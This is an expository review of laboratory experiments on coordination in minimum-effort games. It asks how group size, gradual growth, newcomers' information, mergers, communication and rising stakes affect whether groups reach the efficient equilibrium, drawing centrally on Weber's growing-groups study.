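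A lower cost also partly made up for a larger group. In later rounds, pairs facing a cost of $9 and groups of four facing a cost of $1 cooperated at similar rates, as the threshold implies, but groups of ten at $1 also cooperated considerably more than groups of four at $9, which the threshold does not imply. First-round cooperation was much higher whenever cooperating was cheap. One likely reason is that more people will cooperate regardless of what others do when it costs only a dollar. The threshold was better at predicting whether cooperation would last than whether people would try it, which fits the hopeful first choices in the 1990 experiment.

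In further sessions, Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size halfway through, keeping the cost at $9. When participants moved from pairs to groups of four, first-round cooperation stayed high at first but fell to 17 per cent by the last game. When others moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Participants met new partners in every game, so those who moved to larger groups had experience from earlier games but no shared history with the people they joined.

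If doubt about the others is the obstacle, removing the doubt should remove the effect of group size. Groups of four at the $9 cost hardly ever cooperated, but when members could chat freely before each game, almost everyone cooperated in the first round and about 80 per cent did in later rounds. The theory was partly wrong when Boczoń and colleagues required only two of the four to cooperate, which leaves each player hoping that somebody else will do it. These groups succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds, less often than pairs, as predicted. But the theory also predicted that they would succeed less often than groups that needed all four, and those groups never succeeded.

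### Why fixed pairs do better than random pairs

For random pairs under the standard payoffs, the learning model has no drift and the potential function has a tie between equilibria. Consistent with both, players' efforts stayed in the middle of the range. But most fixed pairs reached the efficient equilibrium with the same payoffs. Crawford's formula does not explain this, since it gives a final effort of about 4 when we use his estimates for large groups and take the lowest of two draws instead of fifteen. The model assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum, which is reasonable in a group of fifteen but not in a pair.

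A simplified calculation shows that a player needs less confidence in her partner to try 7 when the two will keep playing together. Suppose a pair will play ten rounds and each player considers two plans. One is to choose 1 throughout. The other is to choose 7 in the first round, continue if the partner does the same, and otherwise drop to 1 for good. If both players start with 7, each earns 130 cents instead of 70 in each round, a total gain of 600. If only one does, she earns 10 cents instead of 70 in the first round, a loss of 60. Trying 7 is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner will also try it is above 60/660, or about 9 per cent. For a player who meets a new partner each round, that chance must be above 50 per cent.

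Larger fixed groups have this advantage too, but for them the 9 per cent is the required chance that all the other members try 7. Each of those members must then be about 30 per cent likely to try 7 in a group of three, 71 per cent in a group of eight and 85 per cent in a group of sixteen. Staying together therefore helps pairs most.

The figure for three is too optimistic, since most fixed groups of three failed. Real players also have more than two plans to choose from, and many start in the middle of the scale and adjust as they go. Adjusting is easier in a pair, because a player whose effort was above the minimum knows what her partner chose and can decide whether to wait for her to catch up. In a group of three, she can't tell whether one or both of the others chose less than she did.

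### Whether a good start lasts

The theories differ on whether a large group that has reached the efficient equilibrium will stay there. If players keep making mistakes at the same rate, as in the logit equilibrium, a group's past has no lasting effect, and a large group at 7 should eventually fall to lower effort. In Crawford's model, which Weber later extended to groups that grow, players' deviations shrink as they learn to predict one another, so a group can stay at whatever level it has reached. Crawford criticises the noisy-choice account for leaving out this effect of history, and Goeree and Holt acknowledge the omission. In their three high-cost sessions with pairs, average effort ended at 131, 112 and 135, and the lowest was in the session where players had started most pessimistically.

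The experiments by Caparrós and colleagues with fixed groups of eight show both the strength of the noisy-choice account and this weakness. Under the standard payoffs, the logit equilibrium that best fits rounds 16 to 20 has an average effort of 1.71, the same as the players' actual average. Under the harsher payoffs, where anyone above the minimum earns nothing, the average minimum in the last ten rounds was 1.67, but no group was near that number. Eight of the nine groups had a minimum of 1, and the ninth had a minimum of 7. All eight members of the ninth group chose 7 from the first round to the twentieth, so they never saw a minimum that gave them a reason to doubt each other.

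## Can a large, well-coordinated group be grown from a small one?

Laboratory groups of eight or more usually fall to the worst equilibrium, but many far larger firms and communities seem to coordinate well. Weber thinks this is partly because few of them started large. A firm often begins with a handful of founders, who can coordinate about as easily as a pair in the laboratory. By the time they hire anyone else, they have a record of success that newcomers can learn about.

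The idea of starting with small groups and enlarging them slowly goes back to Weber's doctoral thesis, *Interdependence in organizations and laboratory groups* (2000). The 2006 paper explains why this should work and tests it in the minimum-effort game.

A visible record helps both newcomers and existing members coordinate. A newcomer who has watched a pair choose 7 for several rounds has good reason to choose 7 herself. The pair know she has been watching, so they have good reason to expect 7 from her and to keep choosing it.

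Adding players one at a time lowers the confidence needed in each newcomer. When twelve players start together under the standard payoffs, a player should choose 7 only if they think each of the other eleven is at least about 94 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose instead that eleven players have been choosing 7 together and a twelfth joins. If the eleven are certain of one another, each should stay at 7 as long as the newcomer is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it, which is the same threshold as in a pair. If they think each fellow incumbent is only 98 per cent likely to choose 7, the newcomer has to be about 61 per cent likely to do so. If two newcomers join at once, each has to be 71 per cent likely to choose 7, even if the incumbents are certain of one another.

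### Incumbents and newcomers in the model

Weber's model adds newcomers to Crawford's learning model, in which players adjust their choices part of the way toward the last group minimum. A growth path specifies who plays in each round. People can join but not leave, and everyone knows who is in the group and which members have seen its past minimums.

Incumbents, who played in the previous round, follow Crawford's rule, and the model rounds each result to a whole number from 1 to 7.

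An uninformed entrant has seen none of the group's past minimums. She plays as if it were the first round of a new game, choosing a level that varies from person to person around a common average. This is her first inclination. An informed entrant has seen all the past minimums. She has a first inclination too, but adjusts it once toward the latest minimum before she plays:

**effort = (1 − β) × (first inclination) + β × (last group minimum) + deviation**

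Suppose β, the weight on the last minimum, is 0.5, the group minimum is 7 and the entrant's first inclination is 5. Ignoring the deviation, an informed entrant chooses 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6, while an uninformed one chooses 5. Either choice lowers the group minimum. In the next round, incumbents who chose 7 move down to 6.5 if the minimum fell to 6, and to 6 if it fell to 5.

In this example, the informed entrant lowers the group's minimum by less than the uninformed one, but she still lowers it. She would have chosen 7 only if her first inclination had been about 6 or more, or if β had been at least 0.75. Seeing the past raises a newcomer's effort only if the group has done better than she would have expected. If the last minimum had been 1, an informed entrant with the same inclination would choose 3, while an uninformed one would still choose 5.

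Entrants also affect how predictable the group is. As long as everyone has seen the past minimums, the typical deviation shrinks each round, as it does in a group of fixed size. If even one entrant joins who hasn't seen them, deviations in the model are larger for all players, including incumbents, because they are less sure what will happen.

### What the model implies about growth

Weber compares a group of fixed size with one that starts smaller and grows to that size by adding only informed entrants. In every round, the grown group's choices and minimums are stochastically higher, meaning they are at least as likely as the fixed group's to reach any given effort level. A particular grown group can still do worse than a particular fixed group.

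The grown group gets its advantage in the first round, because a group with fewer players has a higher minimum on average. It keeps this advantage because the adjustment rule never lowers its members' effort faster than the fixed group's, its deviations are never larger, and it never has more people who could deviate.

A second result is that, of two groups that grow only by adding informed entrants, the slower-growing one has stochastically higher choices and minimums. Weber calls a group slower if it starts smaller, is never larger than the other and never adds more people in a single round.

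Both results are comparisons, so neither implies that a grown group will stay at 7. It could also drift down to 1, but later. Weber notes that a group can settle permanently above the lowest level only if the deviations shrink to zero.

The model's prediction is less definite when entrants are uninformed. They make the deviations larger, which removes the second reason for the grown group's advantage, so the group can lose its lead but won't necessarily. Weber therefore had to test both whether growth works with informed entrants and whether it fails with uninformed ones.

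### Growing groups from two to twelve

Each session had twelve students, who played for money. Under Weber's version of the payoffs, each round's result ranged from a loss of 30 cents to a gain of 90. The instructions described each choice as the time a person contributed to her section of a joint report. Earlier work by Weber and others had found that people behaved the same with or without this story.

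In five control sessions, all twelve students played together for all twelve rounds. The twelve growth sessions lasted 22 rounds, with two students at the start and the other ten joining later. Everyone received the schedule for new members at the beginning.

Weber used three similar growth paths. The first two players played alone for five or six rounds. A third then joined, and the group stayed at three for two rounds on one path and four on the others. It took another four rounds to pass through sizes four, five and six. After that, one person joined every round, except that the last two joined together on the third path. Growth was therefore slow only at first. The group went from six members to twelve within five or six rounds, with no pause to recover if coordination worsened after someone joined, and then played four or five rounds at full size.

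In nine of the growth sessions, the waiting students sat in the same room as the players. After each round, the experimenter wrote the group minimum on the board for everyone to see. To keep the players from knowing who else was playing, all twelve students handed in a slip of paper every round, and those who were waiting ticked a box to say so. In the other three growth sessions, the students waited in a separate room and came in one by one without knowing the earlier minimums.

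The table shows the average group minimum at each stage of growth, and the minimum in the first round with twelve players.

| Session | Entrants saw past minimums? | 2 players | 3 players | 4–6 players | 7–11 players | First round with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | **1** |
| **2** | Yes | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | **5** |
| **3** | Yes | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | **1** |
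| **4** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | **7** |
| **5** | Yes | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | **3** |
| **6** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | **1** |
| **7** | Yes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | **4** |
| **8** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | **7** |
| **9** | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | **7** |
| **10** | No | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | **1** |
| **11** | No | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | **1** |
| **12** | No | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1** |

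The pairs coordinated as well as pairs usually do. In every session except the seventh, the first two players had a minimum of 7 for at least two rounds in a row before anyone joined them, and the pair in session 7 settled at 6.

With informed entrants, three of the nine groups grew to twelve members without their minimum ever falling below 7. Three others had a minimum of 3, 4 or 5 at that size, and the remaining three had fallen to 1. Even those three still had a minimum above 1 at nine members, which was better than the results of groups that had started with eight or nine.

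The groups that failed did so in different ways. In session 1 the minimum fell gradually. In session 3 it stayed at 5 as the group grew to nine members, then dropped straight to 1 when the tenth joined.

All three groups with uninformed entrants had a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members. In session 12 the minimum was 1 as soon as the third player joined. In sessions 10 and 11 the third player happened to choose 7, and the minimum stayed at 7 for four rounds until the fourth player arrived. The minimum in the five control groups also fell to 1, and it was never above 4.

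### How much the newcomers learned from watching

In each session without visible history, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 in their first round. At most 40 per cent therefore chose 7, not far from the 31 per cent who did so in the first round of Van Huyck and his co-authors' large groups. This roughly matches the model's assumption that uninformed entrants choose as if they were starting a new game.

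Informed entrants chose higher numbers than the model would suggest. With Crawford's estimates for the large groups of 1990, an average newcomer joining a group at 7 would choose 0.75 × 5.45 + 0.25 × 7, or about 5.8, and ten such newcomers in a row would almost certainly pull the minimum down. Yet in sessions 4, 8 and 9, all thirty newcomers chose 7 in their first round. In the model, an informed entrant adjusts only once, however many rounds she has watched. The last students to join had watched at least seventeen, and a long run of 7s may have persuaded them much more than a single 7 would have.

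A group has to get through every entry, however, so small risks add up. If a group with a minimum of 7 has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it each time one person joins, its chance of keeping it through ten entries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That is close to the three successes in nine that Weber observed. So each informed entrant may have been fairly reliable, even though most of the groups failed to keep a minimum of 7. The choices of the uninformed newcomers suggest a chance of at most 40 per cent at each entry, and at that rate only about one group in ten thousand would get through all ten.

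Weber counted 34 drops in the minimum across the twelve growth sessions, and 24 of them happened in a round when the group grew. Three came before any growth, six after the group had reached twelve and only one during a pause between entries. The minimum fell in about 21 per cent of the 112 rounds in which somebody joined, and in about 2 per cent of the 44 pause rounds between the first and last entries. These rates are rough, since in some rounds of both kinds the minimum was already 1 and could not fall. But they suggest that a group which had absorbed a newcomer was fairly stable until the next one arrived, as one would expect if players' deviations shrink with experience.

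### How strong is the evidence?

Weber compared the groups in their fourth round with twelve players. In the groups with visible history, 30 per cent of players chose 7 and the average choice was 3.89. In the control groups, 5 per cent chose 7 and the average was 3.18. In the groups without visible history, nobody chose 7 and the average was 1.02. These differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02) if every player counts as a separate observation.

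But the twelve players in a session had all seen the same minimums and reacted to them, so their choices were not independent. As Weber acknowledges, treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. He therefore ran a second test that counted each session as one observation and compared only the minimums. In that same round they were:

- 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 7 in the groups with visible history;
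- 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 in the control groups;
- 1, 1 and 1 in the groups without visible history.

One-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, gave a p-value of about 0.1 for visible history against the controls and about 0.07 for visible history against no history. Neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Weber calls the test extremely conservative, and with so few sessions it would probably detect only a very large effect.

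Earlier experiments strengthen the case that the grown groups' success was not due to chance. None of the nineteen groups that started large, including Weber's controls, had a minimum of 7 in the fifth round, whereas three of the nine grown groups had a minimum of 7 when they reached full size. If growth made no difference, the chance that all three successes would be among the grown groups would be about 3 per cent. This calculation cannot replace a larger experiment, because it combines groups from different laboratories and uses a measure of success chosen after the results were known.

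The evidence about visible history is limited because only three sessions lacked it. Weber ran these last, all at Carnegie Mellon University, after two reviewers suggested them. Sessions 8 and 9 had visible history and used the same university and growth path. Both groups stayed at 7 until they had twelve members, while all three groups without visible history collapsed. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, though it involves only five groups.

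Anonymity differed as well as visibility. When newcomers walked in from another room, the existing players knew each one's participant number, so some anonymity was lost, although the existing players sat facing away from the door to avoid eye contact. Weber decided against protecting anonymity by reporting the past minimums to newcomers privately, because the existing players then could not have been sure what the newcomers knew. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from the newcomers knowing the past minimums and how much came from the existing players knowing that they did.

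The experiment also did not test whether slower growth works better, because its three growth paths were too similar. Weber's separate experiment, in which managers set the pace of growth, is more informative on that question.

### Falls at the end

Some groups reached twelve members with a high minimum but did not maintain it. In sessions 2, 4, 5 and 8, the minimum fell in one of the last two rounds. Session 7 reached full size with a minimum of 4, which dropped to 1 soon afterwards. Weber's reported averages for the twelve-player rounds imply that the minimum in the last round was probably 1 in seven of the nine sessions with visible history. It was 4 in session 4 and 7 in session 9.

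These late falls are puzzling, because a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 gains nothing by choosing less, even in the last round. Weber says they are common in this game and suggests that a few players may want to do better than the others, or may expect somebody else to want that. If one member of a group at 7 switches to 1, she earns 30 cents instead of 90, but everyone else loses 30 cents, so she ends the round 60 cents ahead of them. In the last round, unlike in earlier ones, she can do this without damaging the group's future earnings.

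The late falls do not undo the finding that a group can become large while staying efficient, and Weber says he was mainly interested in coordination during growth and just after it. But they make it hard to judge how long that efficiency would last. Groups played only four or five rounds at full size, and the approaching end disturbed the last two, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a group like the one in session 8 would have stayed at 7 for another fifty rounds.

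### What the players learned about growth itself

The players in session 1 seemed to learn that the minimum falls by 1 when the group grows, a rule Weber had not anticipated. In later rounds, several of them expected this drop and lowered their choices to match, which helped cause the drop. Each drop then gave everyone more reason to expect the next.

The model does not include such a rule. Its players react only to the last minimum, whereas those in session 1 also reacted to what had happened at earlier entries, which Weber calls a "higher-order" precedent. A visible record can hurt a growing group even while its minimum is still fairly high. Two groups might both have a minimum of 5, but if one has held that level through several entries and the other has dropped a step at each, an observer has good reason to expect different outcomes when the next person joins. The first few entries may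 therefore matter more than their immediate effect on the minimum suggests, because people learn from them what to expect when the group grows.

### The students who were waiting

The students who had not yet joined did not affect the active players' payoffs, because the group minimum included only the choices of people who were playing. When the first two chose 7, each earned 90 cents. If the other ten had counted from the beginning and had chosen 1, each member of the pair would have lost 30 cents a round by choosing 7, and the pair would have had no success to show anyone.

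Weber promised the students a fixed, "fair" amount for each round they sat out, so their pay while waiting did not depend on how the group played. He did not reveal the amount until the end, in case it influenced the players' choices. To show that it was fixed, the experimenter put it in an envelope at the front of the room. Students had to join when their turn came, and those already in the group could not turn anyone away or choose the order of entry.

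A firm's founders are in much the same position as Weber's first two players, since people they have not yet hired cannot spoil their work. On Hirshleifer's island of Anarchia, however, two neighbours who build high dikes will still be flooded if the other ten citizens leave theirs low, so they cannot start with a successful group of two and invite the rest to join.

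## What decides whether growth holds or breaks?

In Weber's growth sessions, the experimenter set the pace of growth in advance, newcomers had no record of their own, and nobody could turn them away. An effort of 7 cost the same in a pair as in a group of twelve. Other experiments changed each of these conditions, though often several at once.

### Letting a manager set the pace

Weber described another experiment in an unpublished 2005 paper. One participant in each session played the manager and decided how the group would grow. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them then started over and grew their groups more slowly. Both groups reached twelve members with high minimums, of 6 and 7.

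Weber concludes that people in charge of a group may not see at first that it needs to grow slowly. He also thinks a manager who waits for the right conditions may do better than a fixed schedule. A manager can wait for the minimum to recover before adding anyone, whereas on the fixed growth paths, a group whose minimum had just fallen from 7 to 5 still had to take in its next member on time.

Waiting helps only if the minimum recovers, which it seldom does in a large group. In one of the managed sessions it recovered because the players had come to share a rule that the minimum would fall whenever the group grew and rise by exactly 1 in every round without growth. In later rounds, all twelve players acted exactly as this rule implied.

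Suppose a group with such a rule starts with a minimum of 7, which drops by 1 each time someone joins. If someone joins every round, the minimum reaches 1 after six entries. If the manager leaves one round between entries, the group returns to 7 before each new arrival and can keep growing. The players in session 1 of the main experiment had learned only that growth lowers the minimum, so they had no shared expectation that would bring it back up.

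Four sessions are too few to show how often a restart succeeds. The two successful managers had also just seen what fast growth does, so experience as well as the slower pace may have helped them.

### Newcomers from a failing group

Weber's newcomers had only been waiting before they joined, but people who join a firm or move to another country often come from a place that worked less well. In *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, Salmon and Weber (2017) created one efficient group and one inefficient group, then let people move into the efficient one. In some treatments they restricted entry with a quota, a quiz or both. Their 2011 working paper describes a quota of one entrant per round and compares the restrictions with free movement.

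Both the quota and the quiz kept the group efficient, but Salmon and Weber conclude that they worked for different reasons. By the threshold calculation, if the incumbents are certain that they will all choose 7, a single newcomer needs to be only 50 per cent likely to choose it too, but if four join at once, each has to be at least 84 per cent likely. A quota may therefore work by letting the group absorb less reliable people, each of whom can gain experience before the next arrives. A quiz doesn't limit the number of entrants, but it may keep out people who misunderstand the game and reassure the incumbents about those who pass.

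On this reasoning, combining the restrictions need not add much. Suppose newcomers are 60 per cent likely to choose 7, and a quiz raises this to 85 per cent. Four unscreened newcomers would all choose 7 only 13 per cent of the time, too rarely to make high effort worthwhile. One unscreened newcomer, at 60 per cent, passes the threshold, and so do four screened ones, whose chance of all choosing 7 is 52 per cent. Either restriction would therefore be enough, although using both would leave a wider margin for error. Salmon and Weber included the combinations mainly to understand why each restriction works.

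Restrictions also have a cost that the efficient group does not bear. The people it keeps out remain in a group that coordinates badly.

### Merging two groups

A merger brings in many people at once, with habits from their old group. Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, studied this with 204 students in Berlin. They played ten rounds in groups of three, choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. By the tenth round, 19 per cent of the groups had a minimum effort of 40 and 35 per cent had a minimum of 0.

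Fehr then combined the trios into groups of six for another ten rounds. He ranked the four trios in each session by their latest minimum and joined the first with the third and the second with the fourth, so most mergers combined a stronger trio with a weaker one. The members had not known that a merger was coming. Before it took effect, each trio learned the other's latest minimum.

The merged groups began well. Members of the weaker trios raised their effort almost to the level that the stronger trios had maintained. In the stronger trios, 55 per cent of members kept their effort the same and another 20 per cent raised it. Only 10 per cent of the groups that could not communicate had a minimum of 0 in the first round after the merger, but the minimum soon declined, and most of these groups settled at a low level.

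Fehr's figures help to explain the decline. About a fifth of the players from weaker trios did not raise their effort at all, and about 30 per cent raised it by only one level. If each of three newcomers has an 80 per cent chance of raising their effort, all three do so about 51 per cent of the time. Under Fehr's payoffs, raising effort by one level costs 5/8 of what it can earn, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else matches it is above 62.5 per cent. Adding three newcomers at once was therefore too risky, even though most of them raised their effort.

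Fehr also reports that Knez and Camerer's mergers of two small groups ended at the lowest equilibrium in 80 per cent of cases. The percentage is the same for the groups of six in Weber's collected results, so those groups probably did come from mergers.

In some of Fehr's merged groups, members could send messages before each round stating the effort they intended to choose. When messages were free, most groups reached the efficient equilibrium, whatever their members had experienced before. Fehr concludes in the published version of the study, *Costly communication and learning from failure in organizational coordination* (2017), that communication was necessary to prevent coordination failure.

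Members of other groups voted on whether to buy messages, which cost each member 20 points a round. Each member gained 30 points for every level by which the whole group raised its effort. The computer carried out the vote of one member chosen at random. Only 49 of the 96 voters wanted messages. Among players whose final effort was below the median of 20, 69 per cent voted for them, compared with 36 per cent of those above the median.

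The players who had done best were therefore the least likely to pay for protection. Fehr attributes this to people underestimating coordination problems they haven't experienced. In the questionnaire after the experiment, members of the stronger trios rated coordination as easier than members of the weaker trios did. Groups that had gone without messages got a second chance to vote after a poor result, and still only 28 per cent of their members chose communication.

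Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, found similar overconfidence with a different task. Participants in small laboratory "firms" described pictures to a colleague, who had to identify them as quickly as possible. Over time each firm developed its own shorthand, which people from other firms could not use. After a merger, the task took longer. Participants had overestimated how well the merged firm would do, and they blamed the other firm's members more than the clash between the two firms' shorthand. The task was not a minimum-effort game, so the experiment is better evidence of what people expect from a merger than of how a weakest link responds to one.

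### What each side knows about the other

Weber's growth sessions did not establish whether a visible record works because newcomers know the past or because incumbents know that newcomers know it. McCarter and Sheremeta (2013) came closer to an answer in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* by varying who had information about whom.

The experiment had 192 students, who played ten rounds of a minimum-effort game in groups of four. Raising effort by one level cost half of what it could earn, as in the standard game. A quarter of the students then played another ten rounds with the same people. In the other groups, two members left and two members of another group replaced them. Group size stayed the same, so any loss of coordination came from the change in membership.

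Some of the changed groups received no information about past play. In others, one pair saw the other pair's choices from the first ten rounds and the minimums of that pair's old group. In the rest, each pair saw the other's record.

Newcomers reduced trust and made coordination worse. The damage was smaller when existing members knew the newcomers' record, but only if the newcomers also knew the existing members' record. This makes sense because each player needs to predict what the others expect. Suppose you know that I have always chosen 7, but I know nothing about you. I may hold back because I am unsure of you, so you can't rely on my record alone.

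Weber's newcomers had no record, so the incumbents could rely only on the newcomers having seen the group's history, which was sometimes enough. McCarter and Sheremeta's results suggest that when people arrive from another group, newcomers and incumbents each need to see the other's history. But each condition in their study had only 12 groups of four, and groups in the same session exchanged members, so the groups were not fully independent.

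In groups that had been doing badly, by contrast, newcomers mainly made the remaining members distrust each other. Adding new members may therefore not help a failing group much, although the weaker trios in Fehr's experiment did raise their efforts at first when they joined people with a better record.

Newcomers also need time to learn a group's habits. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* uses data from a multiplayer online game. Players who entered a new group contributed considerably less than its existing members, then gradually came to act more like them. The existing members reduced their own contributions only slightly. A slow start does little harm when contributions add up, as they did there, but in a minimum-effort game it holds everyone back. It is therefore much more important in a minimum-effort game that newcomers can learn the group's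 habits before their choices count.

### Growth by choice

In the standard minimum-effort game, existing members have no financial reason to let anyone in. When everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130 cents whether the group has two members or twelve, so admitting a third person can only put a pair's earnings at risk. Weber avoided this problem by making entry compulsory, but a firm or an alliance usually grows only if its founders want new members.

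In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) gave players a reason to expand their groups by letting larger groups earn more. Players could leave their group, and groups could merge. Large, efficient groups came to prevail in most of the experimental communities.

The higher rewards do not make a large group any safer by the threshold calculation. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes this design as keeping the benefit of coordination at twice its cost while the amounts involved increase with group size. The higher rewards do change whether a group wants to take the risk of growing.

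Yang and colleagues attribute the success to "seed groups", whose members made the maximum effort and trusted one another not to panic if the minimum briefly dipped. People who were doubtful at first eventually did the same. After a restart, communities reached efficient coordination faster.

When one member slips, players who lower their own effort toward the new minimum, as in Crawford's learning model, hold the group down even if she goes straight back up. If they keep their effort up, the minimum recovers as soon as she does. They earn a little less each round while they wait, so they need to be confident that she will come back.

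Charness and Yang (2014), in *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods provision*, studied how groups grow through their members' choices in a game where members also have a reason to free-ride. Societies of nine people began as three groups of three. According to their 2008 working paper, *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, each person received 25 tokens a round to keep or contribute. After every three rounds, players learned how much each member of their group had contributed. They could then leave, and those who stayed could expel someone by majority vote. Two groups merged if at least 60 per cent of the members of each agreed.

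In one treatment, larger groups were always more productive. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each person earned about 36 tokens in a group of three and 64 in a group of nine. But for each token she contributed, a member got back 0.49 tokens in a group of three and 0.29 in a group of nine, so she was more tempted to keep her tokens in the larger group. In another treatment, the productivity gains stopped at four members.

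Contributions were high in both treatments, much higher than in groups with fixed membership. Large, stable groups formed when productivity kept rising with size. When the gains stopped at four members, groups were smaller and less stable, and contributions were slightly lower. About a third of the participants started as low contributors and later became good members, helped by a rule that let expelled people join a group again.

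Contributions dropped dramatically in the last three rounds, after the final vote of the second series, when members could no longer expel anyone. Charness and Yang's result is therefore evidence that voluntary growth can work even when members gain by free-riding, but only while the group can still respond to free-riders.

*Breaking Up* (Camera, Hohl and Weder, 2019), a study of economic integration, found that higher rewards for larger groups are not always enough. The 24 participants in each session played both in fixed pairs and in groups of twelve, where they met a random, anonymous partner each round. In every meeting, one player could give up 6 points to provide a larger gain to the other. If everyone always helped, players would average 6.5 points a round in fixed pairs and 8 in groups of twelve.

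Universal helping was an equilibrium in both settings, because the game had no fixed end and everyone could see when outcomes differed across the group. But participants in the large groups helped too rarely to realise most of the possible gains. Raising the extra reward for integration from 3 to 5 points did not improve cooperation. People also cooperated less when different types of player stood to gain different amounts, and support for staying in the large group fell sharply when the gains from integration were unequal.

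The helping game differs from a minimum-effort game because a player always saves points in the current round by refusing to help, but the contrast with Yang and colleagues' experiment is still informative. Both experiments offered more to larger groups. Yang and colleagues let players leave a group or merge with another, whereas Camera and colleagues put people who had been playing in pairs directly into groups of twelve.

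### Raising the stakes instead of adding members

A group can also start with small stakes. In a 2010 experiment in Beijing with 256 participants, Ye and colleagues kept groups at four members and increased the amount each person had to put at risk.

Each player received 20 points a round and could either give a fixed number of points, the stake, or give nothing. If all four players gave, each ended the round with 20 points plus the stake. If anyone gave nothing, the players who had given lost their stake, and the others kept their 20 points. Players then learned only whether all four had given. They did not know how many rounds there would be or how large later stakes would be.

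All groups faced a high stake of 14 points in rounds 7 to 12 (12 points in two of the eighteen sessions), but they reached it in different ways. The table covers the three main treatments, with 18 groups in each.

| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Groups in which all four gave, round 7 | Groups in which all four gave, round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **14 throughout** | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| **2 throughout, then a jump to 14** | 33.3% | 33.3% |
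| **2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12** | 66.7% | 61.1% |

When the stake rose gradually, 11 of 18 groups succeeded in the last round, compared with 3 when the stake was high from the start. The difference over rounds 7 to 12 is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The advantage of gradual increases over a sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06), and the apparent advantage of a sudden jump over a high stake from the start could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

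A difference in accumulated earnings does not explain the result. Ye and colleagues ran ten more groups with a high stake throughout and a larger show-up payment, and only 30 per cent succeeded in round 7.

A player who gave gained the stake if the other three also gave and lost it if any of them did not, so giving was worthwhile whenever she thought success more likely than failure. She therefore had to think each of the others about 79 per cent likely to give, whether the stake was 2 or 14. The gradual increases must therefore have worked by changing what players expected of one another or how willing they were to take the risk.

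In Ye and colleagues' model, each player assumes that every other player has a limit and will give at any stake up to it. After a group succeeds at 12, players facing a stake of 14 are unsure only whether somebody's limit lies between 12 and 14, whereas after success at 2 it could lie anywhere between 2 and 14. In the first round, about 60 per cent of players gave at a stake of 14 and over 90 per cent at a stake of 2. On those figures, someone who has given at 2 has roughly a two-in-three chance of being willing to start at 14, below the 79 per cent required.

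But people cannot have fixed limits of this kind. If 60 per cent were willing to give at a stake of 14 and the rest never would, all four members would be willing in only about 13 per cent of groups, however slowly the stake rose. The success rate of 61 per cent implies that many people who would have refused a stake of 14 at the start became willing to accept it after smaller successes. A supplementary experiment, in which Ye and colleagues asked 24 participants what they expected, also suggests that players became more confident after success and gave more readily when confident.

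When groups faced a sudden jump, a small drop in giving caused many of them to fail. From round 6 to round 7, the share of individuals who gave fell by about 15 percentage points, while the share of successful groups fell by about 40 points. Fewer than half of the groups that had succeeded at 2 succeeded again at 14. With gradual increases, a group that succeeded in one round had a more than 90 per cent chance of succeeding in the next. Groups that failed rarely recovered in any treatment.

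Two features of the design probably made gradual increases more effective. Players could not give slightly less than the stake, so a group could not slip from 7 to 6 and then to 5, as groups do in the standard game. The jump to 14 was also a surprise. If players had known about it from the beginning, they might have prepared for it or hesitated even at the low stakes.

After round 12, Ye and colleagues put everyone into new groups of four at the high stake. In the first round, 86 per cent of those who had experienced gradual increases gave, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Those used to gradual increases started out more optimistic, but the difference disappeared by the next round, after they had played with people who had a different history. They earned no more than the others in their new groups.

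Ye and colleagues cite the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention as an example of the same approach among states. A country that tolerates bribery can undermine the others' efforts, and earlier attempts to reach a treaty in one step had failed. According to the account they cite, dividing the goal into stages helped, but a single negotiation is not enough to show that the stages led to the agreement.

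### Common features and conflicting results

In the successful cases, people had already coordinated on something easier, and each step added only limited new doubt. Weber's groups usually took in one person at a time, and each new stake for Ye and colleagues' groups was only 2 points higher than the last. Larger steps, such as adding three newcomers at once or making the stake seven times as high, often broke coordination. None of these experiments increased stakes and membership together, so it is unclear whether a growing group should also raise its stakes.

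The results for mergers conflict. Combined groups usually failed in the experiments by Knez and Camerer and by Fehr, but communities did well in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where players could merge when they saw an advantage in it. Fehr, by contrast, deliberately joined stronger groups with weaker ones, gave them no choice and offered no extra reward for size. Any of these differences might explain the results, and so might self-selection, if the more trusting players formed the seed groups. Forcing two groups with perfect records to merge would help to separate these explanations.

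People also differed in how well they learned from failure. Two of Weber's four managers slowed down after seeing the minimum fall, but most of Fehr's voters again refused communication after their groups had done badly. A manager who has just added several people can easily connect the fall with her own decision, whereas a member of a merged group can blame the people from the other side, as Weber and Camerer's participants did.

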